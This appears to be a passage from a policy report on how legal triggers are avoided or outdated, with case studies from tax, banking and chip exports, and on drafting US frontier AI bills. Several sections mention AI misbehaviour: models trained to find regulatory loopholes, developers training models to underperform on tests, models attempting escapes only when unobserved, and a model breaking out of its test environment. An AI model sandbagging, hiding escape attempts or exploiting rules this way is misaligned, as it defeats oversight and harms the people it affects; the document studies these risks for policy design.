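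Britain relies more on published guidance, which gives many examples of ordinary planning that the rule doesn't cover. The guidance also openly rejects the Duke of Westminster principle. According to Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013), one of its messages is that taxpayers are no longer free to reduce their bills by whatever lawful means they can devise. HMRC (2020) reports that the independent advisory panel has approved the main parts of the guidance. Courts have to take those parts into account, so HMRC can't change its position just by rewriting a manual.

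Another worry is that a broad rule lets officials choose whom to challenge. In the United States, the IRS stopped requiring examiners in 2022 to get senior approval before raising the economic substance doctrine. Crowell's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win* says that examiners then began raising it more often, without clear guidance on when it was relevant. The British panel is a better check, but it is not fully independent because HMRC's commissioners appoint its chair and members, according to the government's page on the *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*.

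The courts are a further check if they treat the GAAR as a last resort. A Canadian court first interprets the specific provision in the usual way, and turns to the GAAR only if the taxpayer has complied with that provision. In *Dimension Financial*, the US Federal Reserve had no comparable statute to rely on when it tried to achieve a similar result by stretching a definition. Rowe also insisted that judges may not use the GAAR to punish conduct they find immoral or to enforce a general policy that the provisions do not support.

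None of this helps a tax authority that never hears about a scheme, so several countries require people to disclose schemes with certain features. Since 2004 British promoters have had to notify HMRC of many schemes, for example when the promoter charges a premium fee or wants to keep the details from competitors or HMRC. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which the scheme's users must put on their tax returns. The United States and Canada have similar systems. These duties depend on fairly specific triggers, so a promoter can try to design around them too. American and Canadian penalties also encourage taxpayers to disclose. An American company that fails the economic substance test can halve its penalty if it disclosed the transaction, and a Canadian company that disclosed can avoid the GAAR penalty altogether.

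## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The years in the table run roughly from when people were openly using a gap to when a fix took effect. Some of the starting dates are a matter of judgement.

| Case and trigger | Purpose | What replaced the triggering event | Avoidance or drift | Repair | Years to repair | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL: giving someone a copy | Let users get the source code | Running the program as a web service | Drift | AGPL, a separate licence | 5 (2002–07) | Unmodified programs, and everything still under the GPL |
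| US banking law: demand deposits plus business loans | Keep banking apart from commerce | A bank that lacked one of the two | Mostly avoidance | Deposit insurance as the main trigger | 7 (1980–87) | Industrial loan companies |
| Bank capital: credit guarantees | Make banks able to absorb losses | Liquidity guarantees | Avoidance | New accounting, capital and liquidity rules | 6 (2004–10) | Credit from outside banks |
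| SB 53: 10²⁶ operations | Oversee the most capable models | Better training methods | Drift | None yet | Open | Leading models below the number |
| SB 53: deployment, or an incident with severe harm | Give the state and the public evidence of danger | Internal tests and internal use | Drift | Recommendations only | Open | Most internal activity |
| US control on exporting unpublished weights | Keep strong models from hostile governments | Access through an API | Neither, since compliance never fell due | Rule withdrawn | None | Hosted models |
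| Company promises: "release" | Publish safety results when the public is exposed | "Experimental" models and previews | Disputed | SB 53 enforces some promises as written | Open | The company still writes the trigger |
| Chip exports: link speed | Limit China's military computing | Chips with slower links | Avoidance | Limits on processing and density | 1 (2022–23) | The H20 |
| Chip exports: shipment to China | Same | Renting chips abroad | Drift, then avoidance | Licences for large foreign data centres | 4 (2022–26) | Smaller clusters, and chips in the United States |
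| Canadian tax: voting control | Stop trade in tax losses | Control by contract | Avoidance | Supreme Court ruling under the GAAR | 14 (2009–23) | Uncertainty about similar deals |

### How long repairs took

Six of these gaps were at least partly closed, typically after five or six years. The speed depended largely on who could change the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its own limit on links between chips in a year, while Congress took seven to change the legal definition of a bank. But the Bureau took four years to deal with rented chips, partly because its statute covers exports and is unclear about remote access.

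An agency that can correct a rule quickly can also drop the correction quickly, as the Bureau did when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries after six weeks. Corrections also often don't last. Macroresilience's *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency-Resilience Tradeoff* (2009) quotes Daniel Tarullo, a banking scholar who became a Federal Reserve governor, as finding that attempts to close gaps in the rules for securitization were "quickly and repeatedly overtaken by innovative arbitraging measures".

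Five years is a long time in AI. If training methods became six times more efficient every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 7,800 over that period. With a threefold gain each year, it would still fall by a factor of 243.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. So a fixed threshold increasingly catches models that are no longer near the frontier and misses models that are. This helps explain why one group of researchers cited in the paper wants the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶, while Anthropic wants the threshold in American law lowered to 10²⁵. The EU AI Act has no formula for updating its threshold automatically.

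### Five routes round a trigger

The most common way around a trigger is to provide the same function without the triggering event. A web service lets people use a program without receiving a copy, and a laboratory in Shanghai can rent computing power from a chip that never crosses a border. In both cases, the drafters specified a type of transaction that usually carried the risk, but another type later came to carry it too.

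If the trigger is a number, a company can stay below it. Whether this defeats the obligation's purpose depends on what else the company gives up. A smaller model trained by the same method is also weaker, but Nvidia's customers could make up for some of the lost link speed with software.

A company can also divide an activity among entities or places, so that no single part sets off the trigger. Two unrelated developers might each do half of a model's training, or a laboratory might rent 700 chips from each of several providers. Drafters usually respond by writing rules that add the parts together, but then the regulator has to know which parts belong together.

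Qualifying for an exemption is attractive because legislators often write exemptions for small, sympathetic cases and then don't limit their growth. The exception for industrial loan companies grew this way.

Finally, new technology can make a trigger outdated without anyone trying to avoid it. Reasoning models did this to training-compute thresholds because they gain some of their capability from compute used at inference. *Beyond Training* notes that even the most technically detailed defence of the EU's threshold treats enforcement for inference as an open problem.

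A definition can even go out of date before a law is finished. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written only for AI systems, and legislators didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. LawAI thinks only one of the four kinds of harm in the definition, serious harm to property or the environment, plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face.

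Drift often makes later avoidance possible. Companies first offered NOW accounts and chip rentals for ordinary commercial reasons, and others later used them to avoid rules. The same gap may therefore count as drift one year and avoidance the next.

### What a company gains from each route

Yew and colleagues instead classify avoidance of the EU AI Act by how much regulation the company still faces afterwards. Their three tiers are leaving the Act's scope altogether, qualifying for one of its exemptions, and getting into a category with lighter duties.

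These cases all involve avoiding a rule's obligations, but they differ in whether the actor leaves the rule's scope, uses an exemption or moves into a lighter category. A firm might leave the scope by having a person make the final decision on an AI system's recommendation, then arguing that the system has no real autonomy. People tend to rely too much on such recommendations, so the risk may hardly change. Japan used an exemption when it killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exception to the ban on commercial whaling. A company that adapts a high-risk AI system might seek a lighter category by steering the system with written prompts instead of retraining it. It could then deny having made a "substantial modification" and avoid taking on the original provider's duties.

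The tiers describe what the company gains and the five routes describe how it gains it, so the two don't match one to one. For example, staying below a compute threshold can either reduce a company's duties for a model or remove them, depending on the law. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ FLOP normally falls into a lighter category but still carries some duties. Under SB 53, a model below 10²⁶ isn't a frontier model, so it is out of scope.

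The three tiers exclude drift because Yew and colleagues include only conduct that defeats the law's intent and benefits the firm. They do include manipulation of the measurement. A developer could choose benchmarks on which its model looks weak, or train the model to underperform on purpose. Yew and colleagues compare the second tactic to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions during tests. But those devices were illegal, and a developer that rigged a required test would probably also be committing evasion.

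Most of their AI examples are predictions. In June 2025 they found little documented avoidance of the EU AI Act, which was still new.

### When avoidance pays

The legal scholar Victor Fleischer calls this kind of planning regulatory arbitrage. His abstract describes it as restructuring a deal to reduce regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics of the deal" (TaxProf Blog, *Fleischer*, 2010). In his example, a company would be better governed if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax (recounted in Pollman, *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, 2019). The choice is rational as long as the savings exceed the extra transaction costs.

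Suppose a safety law would cost an AI developer $5 million a year in tests, reports and delayed launches. The developer could spend $1 million to redesign its product so that the law doesn't apply, but the product would be slightly worse and lose $1.5 million in sales. There is also a 10% chance that a court would rule that the law still applies, in which case the developer would pay a $10 million penalty plus the $5 million cost of compliance.

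cost of complying = $5 million

cost of restructuring = $1 million + $1.5 million + 10% × ($10 million + $5 million) = $4 million

Restructuring saves $1 million. If the chance of losing in court rises to 20%, restructuring costs $5.5 million and complying is cheaper for the developer. The two options cost the same when that chance is about 17%.

The size of the penalty matters a lot. SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and at that amount the developer would come out ahead unless its chance of losing were above 42%.

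If the developer would have redesigned the product anyway because the new version is cheaper to run, the $2.5 million in redesign costs and lost sales is no longer a cost of avoiding the law. With a one-in-four chance of losing in court, the developer then expects to pay only $3.75 million. So avoidance is cheapest where technology is already moving in the same direction, which is also where an outsider has the most trouble proving that the developer meant to avoid the law.

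Fleischer lists five limits on regulatory arbitrage: legal rules against it, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. Legal rules such as a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) raise the chance of losing a legal challenge. Politics limits large companies because they need officials' goodwill for other things, such as a merger or a favourable ruling. He thinks the professional and ethical limits on lawyers may be "almost trivial" in practice, since this kind of planning is so common.

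Pollman adds a limit that matters for technology companies, which is that a company that relocates must accept the new jurisdiction's laws as a bundle. A developer that moved abroad to escape one safety statute might also have to leave behind investors and skilled staff.

The other is public approval, and Pollman's main example is Uber. The company kept its fares low partly by treating drivers as contractors, and for years its popularity protected it. In 2017, after a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew its licence. One reason was Greyball, software that other parts of the Uber group had used to show officials a fake version of the app. Uber won a short licence on appeal the next year, after changing its local leadership and accepting more oversight. The case is mixed evidence about lawful avoidance, because Greyball was concealment and several of the scandals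 had nothing to do with regulation. Pollman also notes that public pressure works only if people can see what a company is doing.

### Where AI differs

Tax authorities deal with millions of taxpayers, while only a few companies train frontier models. A regulator can realistically know each company, which makes it easier to notice when one changes its methods. But with so few companies, one company's technical choice can leave a large share of frontier models outside a rule.

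Regulators also have much less independent information about AI than they had about banks, which reported to supervisors, or Nvidia's chips, whose specifications anyone could check. Much of what matters about an AI model happens on the developer's own computers. LawAI (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute as having announced serious containment failures of their own that summer. Such announcements are useful, but outsiders can't count the unannounced failures. Public pressure is also weaker against internal use of AI than it was against Uber, whose cars were on the street.

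A late ruling can do more good in tax than in AI. Canada could still claim its tax from Deans Knight after fourteen years, but no ruling can recall model weights once they are published. Other AI harms can still be remedied late, since a developer can correct a hosted model or compensate a company for a break-in.

### Regulated products that can look for loopholes

An AI developer's product can help find gaps in the laws that govern it, which a bank's conduits could not do for the capital rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models find legal loopholes when nobody asks them to.

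Of the study's 72 simulated environments, 32 use real regulations without the amendments that authorities later made to close their loopholes. Another 20 are invented settings with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those settings as fictional worlds.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. In each round:

1. The model read the rules and a description of how the simulation would score outcomes, then wrote several plans.
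2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list and worked out the score.
3. Plans that broke one of the patches added so far earned nothing, and the others earned more if they scored higher.
4. Each successful exploit became a new patch, which the model saw in the next round.

The model rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes in the real regulations, even though it was never told to look for them. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a loophole that a real amendment had closed. Four other open-weight models rediscovered between 46% and 52%.

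In a simulation of American drug patent law, the first patch closed a gap that let patent holders delay a cheaper generic drug with repeated 30-month stays. Congress had closed the same gap in the actual law in 2003. Later patches resembled restrictions that a 2013 Supreme Court decision had made possible, and the patches after those resembled bills that Congress hasn't passed.

When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five environments, the model kept finding new loopholes despite the patches, even after its scores had levelled off. Many patches blocked the wording of a strategy but not its mechanism, so later strategies followed the new wording and worked in much the same way. Making penalties up to twenty times larger delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. When asked to criticise its own strategies, the model flagged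 only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

Without any extra training, the same model found 53.75% of the known loopholes when it could write as many plans as the trained one, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one. The model may also have read about some of the historical loopholes, which are publicly documented, though it still found about half of the planted ones.

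The simulation simplifies real institutions, and no court tested the strategies. Gemini judged whether a strategy matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Under one winning plan, air travellers would keep their frequent flyer accounts off unusual bookings, which looks more like hiding from the airline than lawful avoidance. Liu and colleagues treat the study as evidence of a mechanism and don't claim to measure economic damage.

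In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax strategies. For each one, they gave two 2024 models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the strategy's goal, and asked for a plan. A tax expert checked the results. Only 18 of the 72 plans worked, but one of those was apparently new. It used a shared trust fund to give one taxpayer most of a loss and other people most of the matching gain. Newer models would probably do better.

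The same tools can help governments. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 strategies with the US tax authority but published only five, so as not to help people avoid tax. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype meant to find tax loopholes so that lawmakers can close them.

It's unclear whether lawmakers or regulated companies gain more. Lawmakers decide when a law takes effect, so they can spend months testing a draft first. They can also change how courts handle disputes, and a government could reserve access to a very strong model for itself.

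But companies adopt new tools faster than legislatures do. They can study a published law in detail, while the legislature knows little about their plans, and a company may need to find only one gap. Cheaper legal advice would also reduce the cost of restructuring in the example above, which could make avoidance worthwhile for small firms that can't afford specialist lawyers today.

Companies seem likely to gain more unless lawmakers change how they draft and amend laws. AI developers have a further advantage because they can use their own unreleased models, which regulators can't use unless the developers cooperate or the law lets regulators demand access.

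### Triggers that held

The cases in the table give some evidence of how triggers fail, but they can't show how often, because a threshold that works for decades produces no scandal and few articles.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty seems to have held. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, and it banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, explained that such claims were wrong because they didn't properly account for geological differences between the two countries' test sites.

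The seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were almost the same size, close to 150 kilotons, according to seismic estimates. The Soviet Union was apparently testing right up to the treaty's limit, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below a limit. But the treaty limited the size of explosions directly, so staying just under the limit still meant smaller explosions. Other countries could also measure the tests from far away. The limit worked as its drafters intended, though this doesn't show that the treaty slowed the arms race.

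In a less famous example, Spain and Portugal imposed a full capital charge on conduits, and no bank there sponsored one. Researchers would have had little reason to study those two rules on their own, but they needed a comparison with countries where banks had used conduits heavily.

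## Drafting AI obligations by trigger, by purpose or by both

The capital rules in Spain and Portugal worked because a bank gained nothing by changing the form of its guarantee. Drafters of AI laws seldom have such a simple remedy. They must decide how much of an obligation to fix in advance with a trigger, and how much to leave open so that a regulator or court can respond to what developers do next.

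### How often the same question comes up

Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. A rule is expensive to write because officials have to work out what the law should require before anyone acts, but they do this only once. Under a standard, each developer has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it, so much of the expense recurs with every case. A rule therefore becomes a better choice than a standard as the same question comes up more often.

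Suppose a rule costs $2 million to research and write and $10,000 to apply each time. A standard on the same subject costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 to apply, mostly for lawyers and expert witnesses. The rule costs $1.8 million more at the start but saves $90,000 with each use, so it is cheaper after twenty uses.

Kaplow's argument depends on the number of decisions, so having only a few companies that train frontier models is not enough to favour standards. These companies change their models constantly. If five developers each update a model every two weeks, someone has to decide 130 times a year whether an update needs a new safety report, and a rule makes sense for that. A standard is better for deciding whether a company has rearranged its business to escape the law, because that question may come up only once every few years.

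AI complicates the calculation because rules about it go out of date. In this example, a rule that lasts ten years needs only two uses a year to be worth drafting, but a rule that drafters have to rewrite every year needs twenty.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A compute threshold misses some dangerous models partly because it is a simple rule. A more detailed rule could also count distillation and inference and still let developers know in advance whether it applies to them, but it would take more work to write and need revising more often.

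### Standards behind simple rules

In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the legal scholar David Weisbach argued that a standard can keep tax rules simple. A rule written for ordinary transactions could ignore strange ones if they stayed rare, but if the rule taxes a strange transaction lightly, advisers will make it common. The legislature then adds a special provision, and advisers look for gaps in that provision. If a general standard backs up the rule, drafters can leave out most strange cases.

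For AI, the special provisions would be those Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, such as a 15% test for fine-tuning and a threshold ten times lower for models built from other models. A legislature with a general standard could keep a single numerical threshold and skip some of these provisions. But Weisbach's argument works only for techniques that would be rare if the law didn't reward them. Distillation and long reasoning are already common, so leaving them to a standard would send routine questions to court.

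Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan were less hopeful about broad wording. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they used "creative compliance" for what tax lawyers call avoidance. They studied British accounting, where companies had kept debts off their balance sheets and regulators wanted to make them report the economic substance of a deal instead of its legal form. McBarnet and Whelan warned that companies and their advisers would press for certainty, and that regulators would respond with guidance that would gradually become a new set of rules to work around.

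This could happen quickly in AI, where a few well-advised companies deal with one small regulator. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, even sets a deadline for it. The bill would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification" to a model, meaning a significant change in how the developer deploys it that calls for a new risk assessment. The regulator would then have 180 days to issue criteria for deciding which changes count.

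The criteria would spare developers 130 separate guesses a year, but a developer could plan its updates to fall just outside them. This would weaken the law less if the broad definition stayed enforceable alongside the criteria, so that meeting them was strong evidence of compliance but not a complete defence.

### Widening the trigger

Triggers joined by "or" are harder to avoid than triggers joined by "and". The old American definition of a bank required demand deposits *and* business loans, so a company could avoid being classed as a bank by giving up either one. If a law covers any developer that passes 10²⁶ operations *or* spends $1 billion a year, a developer has to stay below both thresholds to avoid it.

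The drawback of "or" is that it brings in everything that either trigger covers by mistake. SB 1047's drafters used "and" to avoid covering too many models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics pointed out that cheaper computing would push more and more models above the bill's threshold, so the drafters added a condition that the training compute had to cost at least $100 million. The added condition exempted models that cost less to train, including any that were dangerous.

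The Canary Institute's commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a similar gap in an earlier federal draft, which covered developers based only on their revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. The July FRONTIER Act closed part of this gap by dropping the revenue test from its basic tier. But its heavier duties apply only to developers with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory with no revenue would still not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an outside audit, however much it spent.

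Drafters could also base the trigger on what a system can do. A duty that begins when a model can break into a well-defended network doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train it, so it would avoid the drift that undermines compute thresholds. But somebody has to measure the ability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this trigger gives developers a perverse incentive not to investigate what their models can do. Measurement is also hardest during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

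A trigger based on how people use a system can cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or other services. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

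### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers as companies. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI to finance, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs don't usually change that way after leaving the factory, so drug regulators can concentrate on the product.

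This approach covers a company that spends billions on experiments even if each of its models stays under 10²⁶ operations. It also lets the law address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a powerful training method or many small models working together.

The law's main weakness is that it leaves out smaller developers whose models are dangerous. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, an ability that takes $1 billion of training compute today will take about $28 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They think large developers would still need separate regulation, which is reasonable, but then defining the law's scope by company can be only part of the answer. It also settles only who is covered, so drafters still have to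 decide when each duty begins.

A company could try to escape a $1 billion spending threshold by dividing itself. If a developer split $1.2 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries, each would spend only $400 million, so the law has to count related companies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and labour law already have tests for this, and that a split would be obvious in an industry with so few companies.

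The definition of a related company affects which developers a trigger covers. The July FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might well reject that reading, but adding "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt. The bill also combines affiliates' revenue and spending but not their training compute, so two sister companies might split a training run and each stay below the compute threshold.

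A draft statute by Ball covers direct and indirect control, and counts 25% of the votes as control. Matco's 35% stake in *Deans Knight* would have met that test. But a low threshold can group a small developer with a much larger company. If a large technology company bought 30% of a start-up, the start-up would take on the duties of a company that spends billions, which might discourage the investment.

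### Continuing duties and adjustable thresholds

If developers must report when they release a "new model", they can argue about what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in models they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, a developer would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous. Under these rules, Google could not have left a large improvement out of its reports by calling it a mode of an existing model.

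A fixed schedule would also cover internal models that improve a little every day. But the developer would still decide what counts as "major", and a developer that had not tested for dangerous tendencies would have none to report. Developers would therefore need a continuing duty to test as well as to report. The regulator may also have trouble noticing the few reports that matter among many on models that have hardly changed.

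Letting an agency update a threshold would deal with drift more directly, but the direction of the updates matters. The July FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. One reason to raise the compute threshold is that many models above it will no longer be near the frontier. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But leading models have also appeared below 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover them.

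The bill requires a review at least every two years, which is a long gap when training methods improve so quickly. Canary proposes letting the regulator lower the compute threshold instead of raising it. A better design would allow both, since a fixed threshold wrongly includes some models and wrongly excludes others. An agency with that power could raise the threshold to please a favoured company, so the law should require the agency to publish its evidence and should allow outsiders to challenge the change in court.

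### A general anti-avoidance clause

None of these repairs covers every arrangement a developer might invent. A frontier AI law could therefore add a clause modelled on the general anti-avoidance rules in tax:

> If a developer makes an arrangement with a main purpose of preventing a duty under this Act from applying, and the arrangement creates substantially the same risk as the event that triggers the duty, the developer must perform the duty as if that event had occurred. The regulator must prove both the purpose and the risk, and a court may penalise only conduct that follows a written notice from the regulator.

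"Arrangement" should include technical choices, such as dividing a training run, as well as contracts and company structures. The Act should also state the risk behind each duty, because the Canadian government lost *Alta Energy* when the court could not find the purpose the government relied on. The notice requirement protects developers from surprise penalties, but it will probably come too late for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

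#### A model below the compute line

Suppose a law uses SB 53's threshold and a developer trains a leading model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A court would need to find that staying under 10²⁶ was a main purpose of the training plan. Good evidence would be messages showing that engineers wanted a longer run and lawyers stopped it, along with the developer's later use of an unusual technique to recover the lost ability. The court would also need test results showing that the model was about as dangerous as models above the threshold.

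The Claude models released under the threshold in 2026 would almost certainly fall outside the clause, because Anthropic disclosed the figure and had asked for a lower threshold. A developer with a worse motive could still cite SB 53's findings on smaller companies and models behind the frontier, and argue that the legislature knowingly left out everything below the threshold. That argument is weaker for a leading model from a large company, which fits neither description.

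#### An internal model

OpenAI's July test would not meet the clause either, because escaping a duty was apparently not its purpose.

A laboratory might instead cancel a launch after legal advice, then have its staff type customers' requests into the model and email back the answers. The court could infer a purpose of avoidance from the timing and from how slow and expensive the new service was. It would then have to ask whether customers could still get dangerous help. If staff read every request and refused the dangerous ones, the arrangement would reduce the risk of misuse, and the regulator should lose any claim under a duty aimed at that risk.

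#### A partner-only preview

SB 53 already counts ordinary use by partners as deployment, so the clause is unnecessary here. It would matter under a law whose duties began at "general availability". Suppose a developer sold a "preview" to 5,000 companies for a year at full price. The court would look for evidence that the developer kept the "preview" label to delay its safety report, and would compare the companies' access with what the public would have had.

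A short preview for a few organisations that defend computer networks would be different. It would let them fix weaknesses before attackers get the model, and the developer could watch how they use it. A regulator would have trouble proving either the purpose or the risk.

The clause therefore does little about drift, which has caused most of the AI gaps so far. A legislature could remove the purpose test and apply each duty whenever the risk was substantially the same. That would cover drift, but every developer would have to guess whether a court would find its model about as risky as one above the threshold.

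### Objections to purpose-based duties, and the replies

That guess is a serious problem when penalties are heavy. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and large civil fines raise similar fairness concerns. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for some violations, so one misreading of a vague duty could cost it $100 million over a hundred days.

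The same bill contains a partial answer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only through an order that gives reasons, lists the restrictions and explains how to get them lifted. The heaviest penalties, up to $10 million a day, apply to a developer that disobeys the order. The broad test therefore limits when the Secretary can act, and the developer gets a specific instruction before it can be punished under that power.

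That addresses notice but not planning, because a company could spend heavily on training a model and then learn that it can't use the model. Binding advance answers, like Canada's tax rulings, would help, and should be practical because there are so few large developers.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to apply a broad test well. The new regulator in the July FRONTIER Act would be especially weak because, as Canary points out, the bill gave it no money and no power to demand documents. It could hardly use the model clause, since the best evidence of a company's purpose would be in its internal messages.

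Kaplow's argument is part of the reply. Writing a good rule also takes expertise, and the drafters need it before they have seen the technology they are regulating. Under a standard, the regulator can examine the actual model and hire outside experts for that case. But this helps only if the regulator has money and investigative powers. A legislature that won't provide them should probably stick to simple triggers that outsiders can check.

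Political misuse is a harder objection to answer. A president's appointees could use a phrase like "substantially the same risk" against a company that had criticised the government, or overlook the same conduct by an ally. A broader statute would have made the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic easier to defend.

Specific wording didn't prevent that order, so limits on procedure may matter more. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional suspension expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. The government has to justify the order at a fast hearing, and the developer can go to court. These protections help, but customers may leave during a 45-day suspension, and winning the case would not bring them all back. The risk of misuse is a good reason to require public explanations and early review by judges, and to keep the broadest powers for emergencies.

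Small developers may respond to a vague duty by avoiding lawful work. A large company can pay lawyers for an opinion on a new training method, but a university group or a start-up may drop the method. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, defended "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" by saying it spares smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

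Purpose-based duties could likewise apply only above a spending threshold. Small developers would then face only clear triggers for specific dangers. This gives up some coverage, since a small company can publish a dangerous model, but it spares many harmless developers the uncertainty of purpose-based duties.

### What starts each duty in the federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act the day before. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, doesn't override stronger state laws. The July version is still a useful test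 of drafting because it combines nearly every kind of trigger.

| Bill | Duty or power | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Public report on a model | Deploying a new or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations |
| FRONTIER, July text | Incident report within 72 hours | Reasonable belief that a listed incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER, July text | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries on internal use | Being a frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
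| FRONTIER, July text | Continuing outside assessment | Same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
| FRONTIER, July text | Emergency suspension | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR | Government approval | Planned release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI | Government testing | Planned internal or external deployment |
| SAFE AI | Limits on the growth of capabilities | A requirement from the regulator |
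| SAFE AI | Liability | An unintended action by a model against a third party |

The July FRONTIER Act would have handled the attack on Hugging Face much better than SB 53 did. It counts loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, without requiring an injury or a minimum amount of damage. Canary reads this to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, but wants the bill to define "loss of control" so that developers can't dispute the point. Canary also warns that a developer could report fewer incidents by training models to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching.

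The bill also handles partner-only previews sensibly. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons may delay the public report until the first ordinary deployment, but must send the report to the regulator straight away.

But all of these duties depend on the compute threshold. The revenue and spending tests apply only to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that spent $20 billion but kept every training run below that compute threshold would have no duties under the bill, and the Secretary could not suspend its models. Kaplan has suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier this way. The bill also allows the threshold to be raised, which would widen the gap. Replacing the "and" between the compute and spending tests with an "or" would close it.

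MONITOR has the strictest release requirement, since a developer can't release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But a release licence doesn't cover a company that never releases its model. It also comes too late to cover a test like OpenAI's in July, unless the bill's other duties begin earlier.

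The SAFE AI Act goes further because government evaluators inside the companies would also test models before internal deployment. Drafters would still have to define when internal deployment begins, or a developer could describe months of useful work as an experiment. The liability provision doesn't depend on that definition, so Hugging Face could rely on it whether or not OpenAI had deployed the models. However, liability helps only after the harm, and only if the victim finds out who caused it.

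The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This is the broadest purpose-based power in the three bills. Officials could use it to respond to a new training method without waiting for Congress to change a number in the law, but it would also give them the most room for error or favouritism. In a statement titled *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said the bill was "built to adapt as the technology changes".

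Hashim and colleagues report that the law's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. By then, any compute figure that Congress wrote into the law could be badly out of date, so the law may need updating before most of it applies. All three proposals also face an earlier deadline, because the current Congress ends in January 2027 and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any that have not passed.
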